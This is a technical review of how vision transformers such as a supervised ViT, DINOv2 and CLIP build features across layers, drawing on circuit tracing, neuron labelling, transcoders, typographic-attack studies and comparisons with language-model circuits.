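$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u').$$

Here $m$ is the model's score for the correct class minus its average score for all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ over the dataset. Suppose $u$ has an activation of 3 and a median of 0, raising $u$ by 1 raises $d$ by 0.5, and raising $d$ by 1 raises $m$ by 2. The importance is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3, which is the predicted drop in $m$, through $d$ alone, if $u$ returned to its median. Because this estimate is linear and attention and MLPs are not, actually removing the feature could have a different effect.

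ViT-B/16 represents an image as 197 tokens, including the class token, so each pair of features has 197 × 197 = 38,809 possible connections between tokens. The researchers add these together and treat each feature as one node, with its activation averaged over the image. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, and computing all the connections for one image takes a few seconds.

Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy, partly because attention and rescaling steps distort them. The researchers adapted LibraGrad, an existing correction that removes or rescales some of the paths gradients take backwards through the model. After the correction, the contributions of the features and of the model's constant terms add up to the model's output.

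To find a circuit, the researchers start in the last layer and keep the $k$ features that matter most for the class. They then keep the $k$ features in the previous layer with the strongest total connection to those already chosen, and repeat this back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked each feature by its total effect on everything after it, which can favour features that matter to the output but are only weakly connected to the rest of the circuit.

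### From green to Granny Smith

The paper's main example is a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, which the supervised ViT-B/16 classifies correctly. With three features kept per layer, the circuit consists mainly of green-colour features in layers 0 to 5. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they respond more specifically to round fruit. A feature that fires only for Granny Smiths appears in layer 9 and continues to the last layer, where it contributes most to the classification.

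The order matches the census of labelled features, but the circuit adds the causal claim that the apple feature depends on both colour and shape. A direct test would be to recolour the apple red, or show a green cube, and check whether the layer 9 feature weakens in both cases. The circuit's connections are estimates for a single photograph.

Other circuits show parts joining to form objects. A teapot's handle and body appear as separate features in layer 8, before the model predicts a teapot. For a street sign, the features that respond to the lettering represent stripes in layer 0, diagonal lines in layer 1, curves in layer 2, and letters and numerals from layer 3. However, the early features in CLIP's circuits for a wall clock and an oscilloscope mostly represent the background. The clock's numbers appear in layer 6 and its tick marks in layer 7, with no line or curve features visible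 before them. Such features could exist but have been left out, because the circuits keep only a few features per layer.

In the freight car circuit, the final "freight car" feature draws on features for wheels, containers and graffiti in the previous layer, layer 9. Graffiti is not part of a freight car, but it often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. The researchers removed the graffiti feature and one similarly misleading feature for each of six other classes. The model became better at separating real members of these classes from images that contained only the misleading cue, and its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 is perfect). ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model therefore uses these layer 9 features to recognize objects, though the test measured its final answers and not the activation of the freight car feature.

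### How well the circuits explain the model

The researchers scored circuits on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. Faithfulness measures how much of the class score a circuit $C$ accounts for when only its features keep their real activations:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $G$ is the full set of features and $\emptyset$ is an empty circuit. Causality measures whether the features in a circuit affect one another. The researchers remove a circuit's features at one layer and record the average percentage by which its features in later layers weaken.

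| Circuit | Faithfulness, supervised (%) | DINOv2 | CLIP | Causality, supervised (%) | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 35.6 | 33.9 | 31.1 |
| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 | 46.9 | 42.2 | 40.3 |
| Backward selection | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 | 48.6 | 43.4 | 43.0 |
| Backward selection and gradient correction | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 53.8 |

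Each of the high faithfulness scores summarizes circuits of many sizes, from empty to the whole dictionary, so 94.1% is not the score of the three-feature circuits in the examples. The researchers also count any value above 100% as 100%, so a circuit that overshoots the model's output gets a perfect score. And a circuit can be faithful without any internal structure. If the last layer's features alone produced the right class score, the circuit could score well even if its earlier layers were wrong.

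Causality bears more directly on hierarchy, and the margin over random features is much smaller on this measure, at about 19 to 23 percentage points. A rival method that looks for features with strong effects on later layers scored 57.2%, 54.8% and 55.1% on causality, equal to or slightly better than the new method. Its faithfulness was much lower, at 56.3%, 41.3% and 36.7%, so a method can evidently find features that drive one another without explaining the output well.

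Even a causality score of 100% wouldn't prove that the model builds complex features from simple ones. If a green feature in layer 3 simply continues into layer 4, removing it from layer 3 weakens the layer 4 version.

### From contrast to line to curve

Curves are a clearer case because researchers can compare them with InceptionV1's curve circuits. The team replaced the class score in its formula with the activation of one feature, L3#801, which detects the upper half of a curve. In the supervised model, colour-contrast features in layer 0 contribute to a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors contribute to a curve detector in layer 2, and line and curve detectors together contribute to L3#801. DINOv2 and CLIP also have circuits in which detectors for lines at different angles contribute to curve detectors.

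This is the same sequence of steps as in InceptionV1, found in three transformers trained in different ways. It is the best evidence that the third claim about InceptionV1, that the network computes later features from earlier ones, also holds for transformers. A curve could plausibly be built from lines, whereas a clock and its background may be linked only because they often occur together.

The evidence from InceptionV1 remains stronger. Its weights show where each short curve must lie for the larger curve feature to fire, and Cammarata and colleagues built a working copy of the circuit by hand. The transformer circuit sums over all tokens, so it shows that line features contribute to a curve feature but not that the lines have to lie along the arc. The first few steps could also take place largely inside single patches, since early features in the census were mostly local. An MLP could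 then join two lines into a curve without attention. The circuit can't show how the model joins a curve that crosses from one patch to the next.

### Copied and composed features

A connection between two layers can mean that the second layer computed something new, or only that the residual stream carried an old feature forward. The researchers distinguished these cases in the Granny Smith circuit by comparing the features' directions. If a feature in layer 4 points in nearly the same direction as one in layer 3, it is probably a copy.

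Features were often copied from one layer to the next. For each feature in the circuit, the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction was always in the circuit too. The strongest connections also ran between the most similar features, except from layer 0 to 1, from 3 to 4 and from 8 to 9. Much of the long green stretch at the start of the circuit is therefore probably one signal that each layer's dictionary finds again. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) likewise describes most residual-stream features in language models as fairly stable from layer to layer.

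The team gives an example of composition from layer 3 to layer 4. Features L3#1283 and L3#1438 connect to L4#58 with similar strength, with cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). Their sum has a similarity of 0.62 with L4#58, which the researchers take as a sign that the two features jointly produce it.

The rise to 0.62 is weaker evidence than it looks. If $a$ and $b$ are two directions of length 1, the similarity of their sum with a third direction $t$ is

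$$\cos(a+b,\,t) = \frac{\cos(a,t)+\cos(b,t)}{\sqrt{2+2\cos(a,b)}}.$$

With 0.44 and 0.48 in the numerator, a result of 0.62 implies that $\cos(a,b)$ is about 0.1, so the two features are almost unrelated. Any two nearly unrelated directions with these similarities to a target would give about 0.62 when added, whether or not the model combines them. The most similar single feature in layer 3 has a similarity of 0.68, higher than the pair's, so L4#58 could be partly a copy of that feature. The better evidence for composition is that two connections are about equally strong. Since the circuit's early features mainly detect green, the resulting feature may be just another colour feature.

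Similar directions are good evidence that a later feature copies an earlier one, but they are a poor test of whether the model built it by combining earlier features. An MLP can combine a line feature and a corner feature into an output whose direction is unrelated to either, so a feature computed from others might have near-zero similarity to all its inputs. Measuring composition would require removing each input separately, then both, and checking whether the later feature depends on the two together.

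The researchers found that error terms play a significant part in the steps from layer 0 to 1 and from layer 8 to 9. Error terms have no interpretation, so part of the change from round fruit to Granny Smith, which happens between layers 8 and 9, remains unexplained. An error term also contributes to the feature described earlier for the left side of objects.

Copying also affects the depth profile. Because each layer has its own dictionary, a colour feature that continues through six layers can add to the colour count in all six. Counting each feature only at the layer where the model first computes it might show a sharper progression than the census does. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers at once. A crosscoder can represent a persistent feature once, which removes the duplicates.

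Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined the split between copying and composing more fully in another image model. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, they studied 10,000 dictionary features from near the end of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network whose layers also add to a running signal. They called a feature simple if a linear model could recover it from early layers, and complex if it could do so only from late layers. Colours and lines were among the simple features, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

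In the ResNet, the 100 simplest features developed differently from the 100 most complex. After the third block of layers, the running signal already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex ones took shape gradually, through both the running signal and what each block added to it. The Granny Smith circuit suggests a similar mixture of copying and gradual construction in transformers, although a ResNet has no attention.

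### The routes through attention

The gradients in the residual replacement model pass through attention, so the estimates include attention's effects. But the finished circuit doesn't show which attention head moved the information or between which patches. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that how the class token exchanges information with other tokens may deserve separate study.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, traced these routes as circuits of connections between attention heads and MLPs, without using dictionary features. For each ImageNet class, they took 128 photographs and made a second version of each with the object cut out and the background filled in. They tested connections one at a time by replacing what each carried with its value from the version without the object. If the class score barely changed, they removed the connection.

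In a supervised ViT-B, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the chosen class. Related classes, such as two breeds of corgi or a revolver and a rifle, shared more of their circuits. This is consistent with a hierarchy in which similar objects share earlier steps, but doesn't establish one, because the connections have no labels such as "fur" or "curve".

Circuits for the same class also varied with the photographs used to find them. Of all the connections found in at least one of two circuits, 60% to 80% were in both, so two circuits of equal size would share about 75% to 89% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the model has several partly overlapping ways to reach the same answer.

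The residual replacement circuits support the same conclusion. Circuits for pairs of images from the same class shared more features in later layers than in earlier ones. A late object feature may therefore have many possible sets of inputs. For example, a red apple and a green one could activate the same "apple" feature through different colour features. A circuit diagram for one photograph shows only one of these sets.

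### Which earlier layers feed each later one

Sparse autoencoders represent the activity at one point in a model, so they don't directly describe the computation between two points. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore uses transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input through a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from earlier layers also contribute to the prediction.

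Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two sizes of CLIP patch, 16 and 32 pixels. If $z_i$ holds the feature activations for one token at layer $i$, the predicted MLP output at layer $j$ is

$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W^{\,i\to j}.$$

Each layer's share of the credit is the part of the prediction that lies along the final result:

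$$C_{i\to j} = \frac{(z_i W^{\,i\to j})\cdot \hat{y}_j}{\lVert \hat{y}_j\rVert^2},$$

averaged over tokens and images. The shares for each $j$ add up to 1, and a negative share means that a layer's contribution partly opposes the result.

On patch tokens, most of the credit for each MLP's output went to features at the same layer, and a little went to neighbouring layers. Layer 0 also received some credit at every depth, and Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest this may come from edges and textures that persist. On the class token, the credit was spread across many layers, and several early layers received at least as much as the final one.

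The patch result doesn't rule out a hierarchy, even though each layer appears to depend mostly on itself. The features at layer 8 come from a residual stream that already includes the output of layers 0 to 7. If a layer combined wheels and windows into a car, the car would be attributed almost entirely to that layer, even though earlier layers had supplied the parts. The result is what we would expect if each layer transforms its input, but it doesn't show what that input contained.

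The class-token result is puzzling, because this token holds little information about the image in early layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues interpret the spread as a sign that the token accumulates meaning over depth. But the early layers may get some of their share for output that doesn't depend on the image. The formula for $\hat{y}_j$ has no constant term, so the features must also supply any part of the MLP's output that is the same for every image. The early class token is almost the same for every image, so its features could easily supply that part. Subtracting the average output before computing the shares would show how much of the early layers' share depends on the image.

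The researchers checked the scores by removing layers' contributions to the final MLP's output in the model with 32-pixel patches. On 100 ImageNet classes, removing the contribution of each image's top-ranked layer cut accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%, while keeping only those of the top four layers left it at 80.6%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, removing the top layer's contribution cut accuracy from 61.3% to 59.7%, and keeping only the top four cut it to 60.0%. The ranking is convincing only on the ImageNet classes, because on CIFAR-100 keeping the top four layers was hardly better than removing the top one.

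The transcoders are also least reliable in the early layers, where lines and curves form. With 32-pixel patches, replacing all 12 MLPs on the class token alone gave 80.9% accuracy on the ImageNet classes, compared with 80.4% for the original model. Replacing them on every token reduced accuracy to 68.9%, but replacing only those in the last five layers didn't lower it. Small errors in early patch tokens evidently build up as later layers use them. This is mild evidence that later layers depend on earlier ones, but it doesn't identify the features involved. The transcoders also model only the MLPs and leave attention unchanged.

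### The order in which training settles the layers

The evidence is mixed on whether early layers settle first in training, as one might expect if late features depend on early ones. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) cites several studies that found they do, though it notes that researchers disagree about the reason. Järve and colleagues found that individual features settled in late layers before early ones in a small 12-layer vision transformer trained for 300 passes through ImageNet.

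A feature counted as stable if its average position moved by less than half a layer and it spent at least 70% of its active time within one layer of its main position. By this measure, the shallow layers never became as stable as the deep ones. A feature counted as migrating if it moved by more than one layer. At most 4% of the features from any layer and training stage migrated deeper, while movement towards earlier layers averaged about 2.5 layers where it was strongest.

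In the ResNet-50 study, the features that mattered most for classification also became readable from earlier layers over training, as if the network had found shorter ways to compute them. More complex features tended to appear later in training. In Järve and colleagues' transformer, features specific to one class rose from 70 of 825 (8%) after the first pass to 461 of 1,406 (33%) at the end. Simple features can therefore appear first in training even if the deep layers settle first.

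These results are only weak evidence against bottom-up assembly, because features need not settle during training in the order the finished model computes them. A late layer might settle early because the loss gives it a steady target, such as separating cats from dogs, while earlier layers are still learning to produce better inputs for it. Movement towards earlier layers is also compatible with a hierarchy that has fewer steps. The results do count against the stricter view that each layer must finish learning before the next can begin.

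Järve and colleagues studied only class tokens, which weakens the challenge further. A cat feature could move from layer 9 to layer 7 of the class token because attention began collecting it from the patch tokens sooner, even if it was still built from the same parts there. The shallow layers may be unstable partly because the early class token contains so little. Each dictionary also came from a single training run, so some apparent movement could occur because the dictionaries found different features.

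## How the training objective changes the profile

Vision transformers seem to represent colours and textures in earlier layers than objects, whether they learn from captions, class labels or images alone. The training objective has a clearer effect on the later layers, where it changes which high-level concepts are common and how suddenly they appear. Most of the evidence comes from neurons, not dictionary features. The compared models also learned from different images, so the data may explain some of their differences.

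### Naming neurons with CLIP

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) makes the widest comparison, labelling neurons in four 12-layer vision transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. A neuron here is one of the 768 values that each layer's MLP outputs, not one of the MLP's hidden units.

An automatic tool called CLIP-Dissect chose the labels. The researchers ran 113,305 images through each model and recorded how strongly every neuron responded. CLIP then estimated how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted each image. For neuron $k$ and word $c$, the tool computes

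$$\text{score}(c,k) = \sum_{D}\log\big[1 + w_D\,(p(c\mid D) - 1)\big] - \lambda \log p(c),$$

where $p(c\mid D)$ is CLIP's probability for the word given image $D$, and $w_D$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how far the image belongs among those that activate the neuron most. An image with $w_D = 0$ adds nothing. One with $w_D = 1$ adds $\log p(c\mid D)$, so a word scores well only if it fits nearly all of the neuron's top images. The last term penalizes words that fit many images in general. The neuron's label is the word with the highest score.

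Many neurons have no good label, so Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those that scored above the average for their layer. This left about 310 to 330 neurons per layer, or roughly 40%. The rule makes layers easy to compare, but it keeps a similar share in every layer, so it can't show whether some layers are easier to interpret than others.

The remaining neurons had 1,450 different labels between them. The researchers sorted these words into nine categories with the help of two chatbots, then checked and adjusted the results by hand:

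| Category | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | green, turquoise |
| Textures and materials | 74 | dotted, woven |
| Objects and machines | 449 | violin, telescope |
| Places and buildings | 270 | library, cabin |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | elephant, mushroom |
| Activities | 154 | golf, cooking |
| Abstract | 127 | habit, adorable |
| Names | 43 | fujifilm, merlin |
| Unknown | 34 | aaa, slashdot |

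The results count neurons, so ten neurons labelled "blue" count as ten colour neurons but only one distinct concept.

### The same start, different endings

In all four models, colours were the main category in the first layer and were almost absent from the last. Textures were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects and natural things became dominant later. Early layers had fewer than 100 distinct concepts, and late layers had about twice as many. Early neurons often shared a label. For example, 19 neurons in the supervised model's first layer were labelled "green".

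A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet showed much the same order. It had more texture neurons than the transformers, which had more neurons for objects and natural things in their middle layers. Only 32 neurons in the ResNet's first measured layer passed the threshold, so its early-layer percentages are rough.

The transformers differed more in their middle and late layers:

| Model | Training task | What stood out |
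|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Choose the right category | Most distinct concepts; many late neurons for natural things |
| DINOv2 | Match a teacher network's output | Places and activities peak in the middle; objects and distinct concepts jump in the last layer |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of an image | Fewest distinct concepts; textures make up almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers |
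| CLIP | Match images to captions | Most object neurons in most layers; activities make up about 25% of labelled neurons in late layers |

MAE's emphasis on texture makes sense given its task. Information about the surrounding grass is more useful for filling in a missing patch of it than the name of the animal standing there. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP's activity neurons also reflect its training task, since captions often describe what people are doing.

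CLIP's 25% amounts to about 77 neurons per layer, or 10% of the 768. Some of these neurons may not represent activities. A neuron that responds to large, smooth lawns could be labelled "golf" because many of its top images show golf courses. Testing it on photographs of empty lawns and of people playing indoor golf would help show whether it responds to lawns or to golf.

CLIP is also used to score its own neurons here, which might bias the results in its favor. But its neurons fit their labels no better on average than those of the supervised model and MAE (all about 0.17), and DINOv2 scored highest, at 0.21. This counts against a general bias towards CLIP's own neurons, though a narrower bias towards activity words is still possible.

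A second measure, which uses no word labels, supports the overall order. The researchers took the five images that activated each neuron most and scored their visual complexity with a network trained on human ratings. Complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2 it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, then rose again in the last layer.

Fine-tuning is a cleaner test because it changes the task but keeps the same architecture and starting weights. Dorszewski and colleagues fine-tuned three of the transformers, either to identify 200 bird species or to classify blood cells in microscope images. On average, fine-tuning reduced the number of distinct concepts in late layers. Blood-cell training increased the share of colours and textures and reduced the share of objects, natural things and activities. Bird training greatly increased the number of late-layer neurons that respond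 to natural things in CLIP, but hardly changed it in DINOv2 or the supervised model, perhaps because they already distinguished birds well. Fine-tuning on a new task can therefore change a model's profile, but the images changed too, so the task may not be the only cause.

### Whether the dictionary census disagrees

The feature census in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found similar patterns in the supervised model, DINOv2 and CLIP. This seems to conflict with the differences between neurons, but the census could have missed most of them.

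None of the census's eleven categories is for activities. A golf feature would probably count as semantic, or as an object if it responded to golf clubs. If a quarter of CLIP's late features represented activities, about 50 of the 200 features labelled in each late layer would be spread across other categories. The census also covered only eleven of the twelve layers and didn't include MAE. If the missing layer was the last one, the census could not have shown DINOv2's late jump.

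The two studies also measured different things. The census drew its features from the residual stream, where a colour feature can persist long after the MLPs stop producing colour signals.

The two studies therefore agree on the broad order, and the neuron study makes finer distinctions among late concepts. Re-sorting the census's features into the nine word categories would test whether CLIP's dictionaries also emphasize activities, and the studies would really disagree if they didn't.

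### How consistent CLIP's features are at each depth

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) scores the monosemanticity of dictionary features at several depths in CLIP's 24-layer ViT-L. The score is the average similarity between pairs of images, measured with DINOv2 and weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature. A feature that fires only on koalas scores close to 1.

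The dictionaries covered only the class token and allowed about 20 active features per image. The ranges below cover two types of dictionary in six sizes:

| Layer (numbered from 0) | Average score, dictionary features | Average score, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.0135 |
| 17 | 0.05–0.11 | 0.0135 |
| 22 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.0135 |
| 23 | 0.12–0.22 | 0.0135 |

CLIP's features respond to more similar images in later layers, as we would expect if more of them represented particular objects. But this similarity score favours objects, as the semantic purity score does, because a perfect detector of red might fire on images that DINOv2 represents quite differently. The highest scores show no clear trend with depth, and some features reach 1.00 even at layer 11. In a user study, people agreed with the score in 79% of comparisons, but all the features they saw came from final layers.

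Differences in method probably explain much of why the neuron scores are flat while Dorszewski and colleagues found a clear trend. CLIP-Dissect focuses on the images that activate a neuron most strongly, while Pach and colleagues rescale each neuron's activations to between 0 and 1 and use every image. A typical image may fall near the middle of that scale, so thousands of unrelated images can outweigh a few meaningful ones. A neuron can therefore have a sensible label and still get a very low monosemanticity score.

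Pach and colleagues also tested SigLIP, the other image-text model, this time using CLIP to measure similarity. Its average score stayed between 0.50 and 0.54 from layer 11 to layer 21, then reached 0.58 to 0.62 at the end of the model. On the same scale, CLIP was already at 0.59 to 0.63 by layer 22. So two models trained on captions can have differently shaped profiles, and DINOv2 may not be the only model that changes a lot near its output.

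### Written words

Pasting the word "tiger" onto a photograph of something else can make CLIP classify the image as a tiger. Researchers call this a typographic attack. The effect suggests that CLIP learns from captions to connect a written word with the thing it names.

Features for letters and numbers are not unique to CLIP. The supervised model's street-sign circuit includes them, and DINOv2's circuit for a weighing scale has one layer 6 feature for the logo and another for the numbers on the dial. Characters help identify objects, so a model can learn to recognize them without captions. CLIP's training also rewards learning what words mean, since a photograph of a bakery sign may well have "bakery" in its caption.

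Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, looked for the attention heads that process text in images in five CLIP models of different sizes. They trained transcoders with a separate encoder for each head, so that every feature belonged to a single head, and scored the features on two measures. The first, clarity, is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, as measured by CLIP. Text features tend to score low because objects with similar lettering, such as a camera and a shop sign, can otherwise look different. A polysemantic feature would also score low, so the second measure estimates how much of a feature's activation comes from patches that contain text.

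Heads with low clarity tended to have high text attribution, and this relationship became much stronger in the last 20% of layers. Late heads therefore seem to specialize in either text or objects. To test this, Liu and colleagues stopped the class token from taking information from image patches through the text heads. The table gives average accuracy across the five models, first on ordinary images and then on three sets of typographic attacks:

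| Change to the model | Ordinary images (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Block heads with low clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Block heads with high text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

Blocking these text heads greatly reduced the effect of misleading text and did little harm to ordinary recognition. This is good evidence that CLIP partly separates reading text from recognizing objects near its output. Liu and colleagues attribute both abilities to CLIP's training objective, but they tested only CLIP models. Researchers could run the same tests on a supervised transformer and on DINOv2, after adding a simple classifier to DINOv2. If those models also had text heads but words pasted onto images rarely changed their answers, training on captions would matter mainly for linking words to objects,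 not for detecting letters.

### Red in the last layer

CLIP's last layer can still pass on information about colour. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, found this by studying the weights of attention heads without running any images through the model. A head's value and output weights combine into one matrix, which they factorized as

$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^{T}.$$

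Each column of $U$ is a direction the head reads from a token, and the matching column of $V$ is the direction it writes to another. The corresponding value in $\Sigma$ is the connection's strength. Because CLIP puts images and text in the same space, the researchers could describe each direction as a combination of a few phrases.

In the last layer of a 24-layer CLIP model, the strongest direction that one head writes matches "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". In the layer before, another head's strongest direction matches phrases about winter. These descriptions depend on the list of phrases, but not on a choice of maximally activating images. The directions come from the weights, which show what a head can write but not how often it writes it.

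This is compatible with the neuron study, which found almost no colour neurons in CLIP's last layer but covered only MLP outputs, not attention heads. A late head could copy "red" from a patch token to the class token without any late MLP computing it. Each layer of the larger CLIP model also has 1,024 directions (64 for each of 16 heads), so colour could account for only a small share of them.

Training on captions encourages CLIP to retain colour information. Suppose a batch contains photographs of a red car and a blue car, identical except for colour, with the captions "a red car" and "a blue car". If CLIP's image vectors contained no information about colour, the model could do no better than guess between the two captions. The image-to-text part of its loss would average at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for these photographs, however well the model recognized cars. Batches as large as CLIP's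 probably often contain near-matches like this, which may differ only in colour, number or setting.

A classifier that labels cars of any colour "sports car" gains nothing from colour once it has recognized the car. It can discard the colour but doesn't have to, because colour helps to identify some classes, such as Granny Smith apples, and the residual stream can carry information that later layers never use.

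Colour features in late layers may therefore be more useful to CLIP than to a classifier, but these results don't show that they are more common in CLIP. Gentile and colleagues used CLIP's text encoder to name the directions, and DINOv2 and ordinary classifiers have no text encoder. A fairer test would be to train two copies of CLIP on the same images, one with the original captions and one with the colour words removed, and compare how well a linear model can recover colour from each layer.

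### Where steering works best

Steering changes a feature's activation to see how the model's output responds. Joseph and colleagues report in their summary that CLIP's middle layers are best for separating attributes and resisting misleading text, but their detailed results are more mixed.

In the hair-colour task described earlier, removing features in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 77.78% to 81.11%, while removing them in layer 11 raised it to 80.56%. All the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably contained 180 photographs, and the difference between these results would be a single photograph. The gap was wider when the researchers accepted larger losses in other groups, with accuracy reaching 86.67% for layer 9 and 83.33% for layer 11. Removing random features changed accuracy very little. The best layers for removing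 backgrounds were earlier than those for hair, so the best depth depends on the attribute.

Joseph and colleagues tested the defence against misleading text in the last layer, where they removed 495 of 49,152 features (about 1%). Accuracy under attack rose from 54% to 79% on one dataset and by 4 to 6 percentage points on two others, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Late layers can therefore be a good place to remove the influence of text, which fits with the text heads Liu and colleagues found there. They tested the defence in no other layer, so the results can't show that middle layers work better.

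Joseph and colleagues also measured how precisely a feature can control CLIP's output. They set the feature to a high value on every patch and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed across a list of 5,000 words. If $P_i(v)$ is the original probability of word $v$ for image $i$ and $\tilde P_i(v)$ is the new one, the feature's steerability is

$$S = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2 ,$$

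where $|I|$ is the number of images. A feature that spreads the probability evenly over $n$ words that were previously unlikely scores about $1/n$. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to fewer than about ten words.

Typically, 10% to 15% of features in the deeper layers passed. At layer 11, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features did, and about 100 of them could push nearly all the probability onto one word. Neurons passed at a similar rate, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons, the features could steer CLIP towards about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the neurons towards only about 50.

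The steerability measure gives higher scores to features with a direct link to a word, which are likely to be more common near the output. A line detector in layer 1 could help the model recognise thousands of objects and still score almost zero because no single word captures its effect. Low steerability in an early layer therefore doesn't mean its features are unimportant.

The best layer for steering a feature may differ from the layer where it first appears. If researchers remove hair colour too early, later layers may recover it from the remaining signals, and if they remove it too late, the model may already have used it to classify gender. The best layer balances these two risks, and it could change with the training objective even if hair colour first appeared at the same depth in every model.

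## How vision and language differ with depth

Vision transformers and language models share most of their architecture, but they take different inputs and are trained to produce different outputs. Their features therefore differ most clearly in the earliest and latest layers. The middle layers look more alike, though the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Researchers have reported that vision models use far more features per token than language models, but much of that gap may come from how the dictionaries were trained.

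### The usual account of language models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) in a text. In the usual account, features in early layers fire on particular words or phrases, those in middle layers represent more abstract things such as a place or a topic, and those in late layers make a particular next token more likely.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a chain of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, the same type of dictionary that Chatzoudis and colleagues later trained for CLIP. The prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. The Texas and name-a-capital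 features together activated "say Austin" features, which raise the probability of that word.

The researchers then tested the chain. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely affected those for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that Texas is a real intermediate step, although the model also used a shortcut.

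*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model completes the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group" when given the first letter, N. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these in turn promote a "say DAG" feature.

Such chains show the order of steps for one prompt, not the number of features of each kind in each layer. Lindsey and colleagues found the method satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from those.

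Features tied to an output word can also be active well before the model writes it. When the language model Haiku was given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before it wrote the second line. Changing these features at the line break affected the last word of the second line, but changing them at later tokens did not. The researchers found planned words like these in about half the poems they examined.

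### Words and pixels as starting points

A language model looks up each token's first vector in a table with one row per token in its vocabulary. Apart from any position information, every "Dallas" starts as the same vector. A dictionary with one feature per token could therefore reconstruct these first vectors perfectly with an L0 of 1.

Image patches, unlike language tokens, don't come from a fixed table, and two photographs almost never share an identical patch. A dictionary therefore has to describe each patch by properties it shares with others, such as being mostly green or having an edge at a certain angle. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a paper on tools for studying vision models, also contrasts discrete language input with continuous visual input.

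Because of this difference, the earliest language features should often correspond to single words, while the earliest vision features should come in graded families. The supervised transformer's curve detectors fit the prediction for vision, since together they cover the full range of angles. Early language features should also be easier to name, since a feature that fires only on "Dallas" can be named after that word.

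The contrast probably weakens quickly with depth. Many words span several tokens, so a language model has to join their pieces, much as a vision model has to join the halves of a corner that the patch grid splits. Attention also starts to add context. Suresh and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia-160m, a small 12-layer language model, and the dictionary after the first layer already used about 30 features per token, far more than a token's identity alone would require.

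### Shuffled pictures and sentences

According to the feature census, middle-layer features seem harder to name in both kinds of model. Suresh and colleagues tested another possible similarity by scrambling the input. They cut photographs into squares 28, 56 or 112 pixels wide, shuffled the squares and ran the result through CLIP's ViT-B/32. For Pythia, they shuffled text in runs of 1, 2, 6, 10 or 30 words. They counted how many features were active per token, using dictionaries trained on normal photographs and text. The table shows the count for normal input and how it changed with the finest shuffling.

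| Layer (of 12) | CLIP, normal | CLIP, change | Pythia, normal | Pythia, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 989 | +0.7 | 29.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 758 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 1,008 | 0.0 | 13.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 935 | +6.4 | 21.4 | +3.4 |
| 5 | 965 | +7.9 | 22.3 | +9.3 |
| 6 | 966 | +38.0 | 32.0 | +11.7 |
| 7 | 1,007 | +0.3 | 45.9 | +26.3 |
| 8 | 984 | +4.5 | 65.5 | +37.1 |
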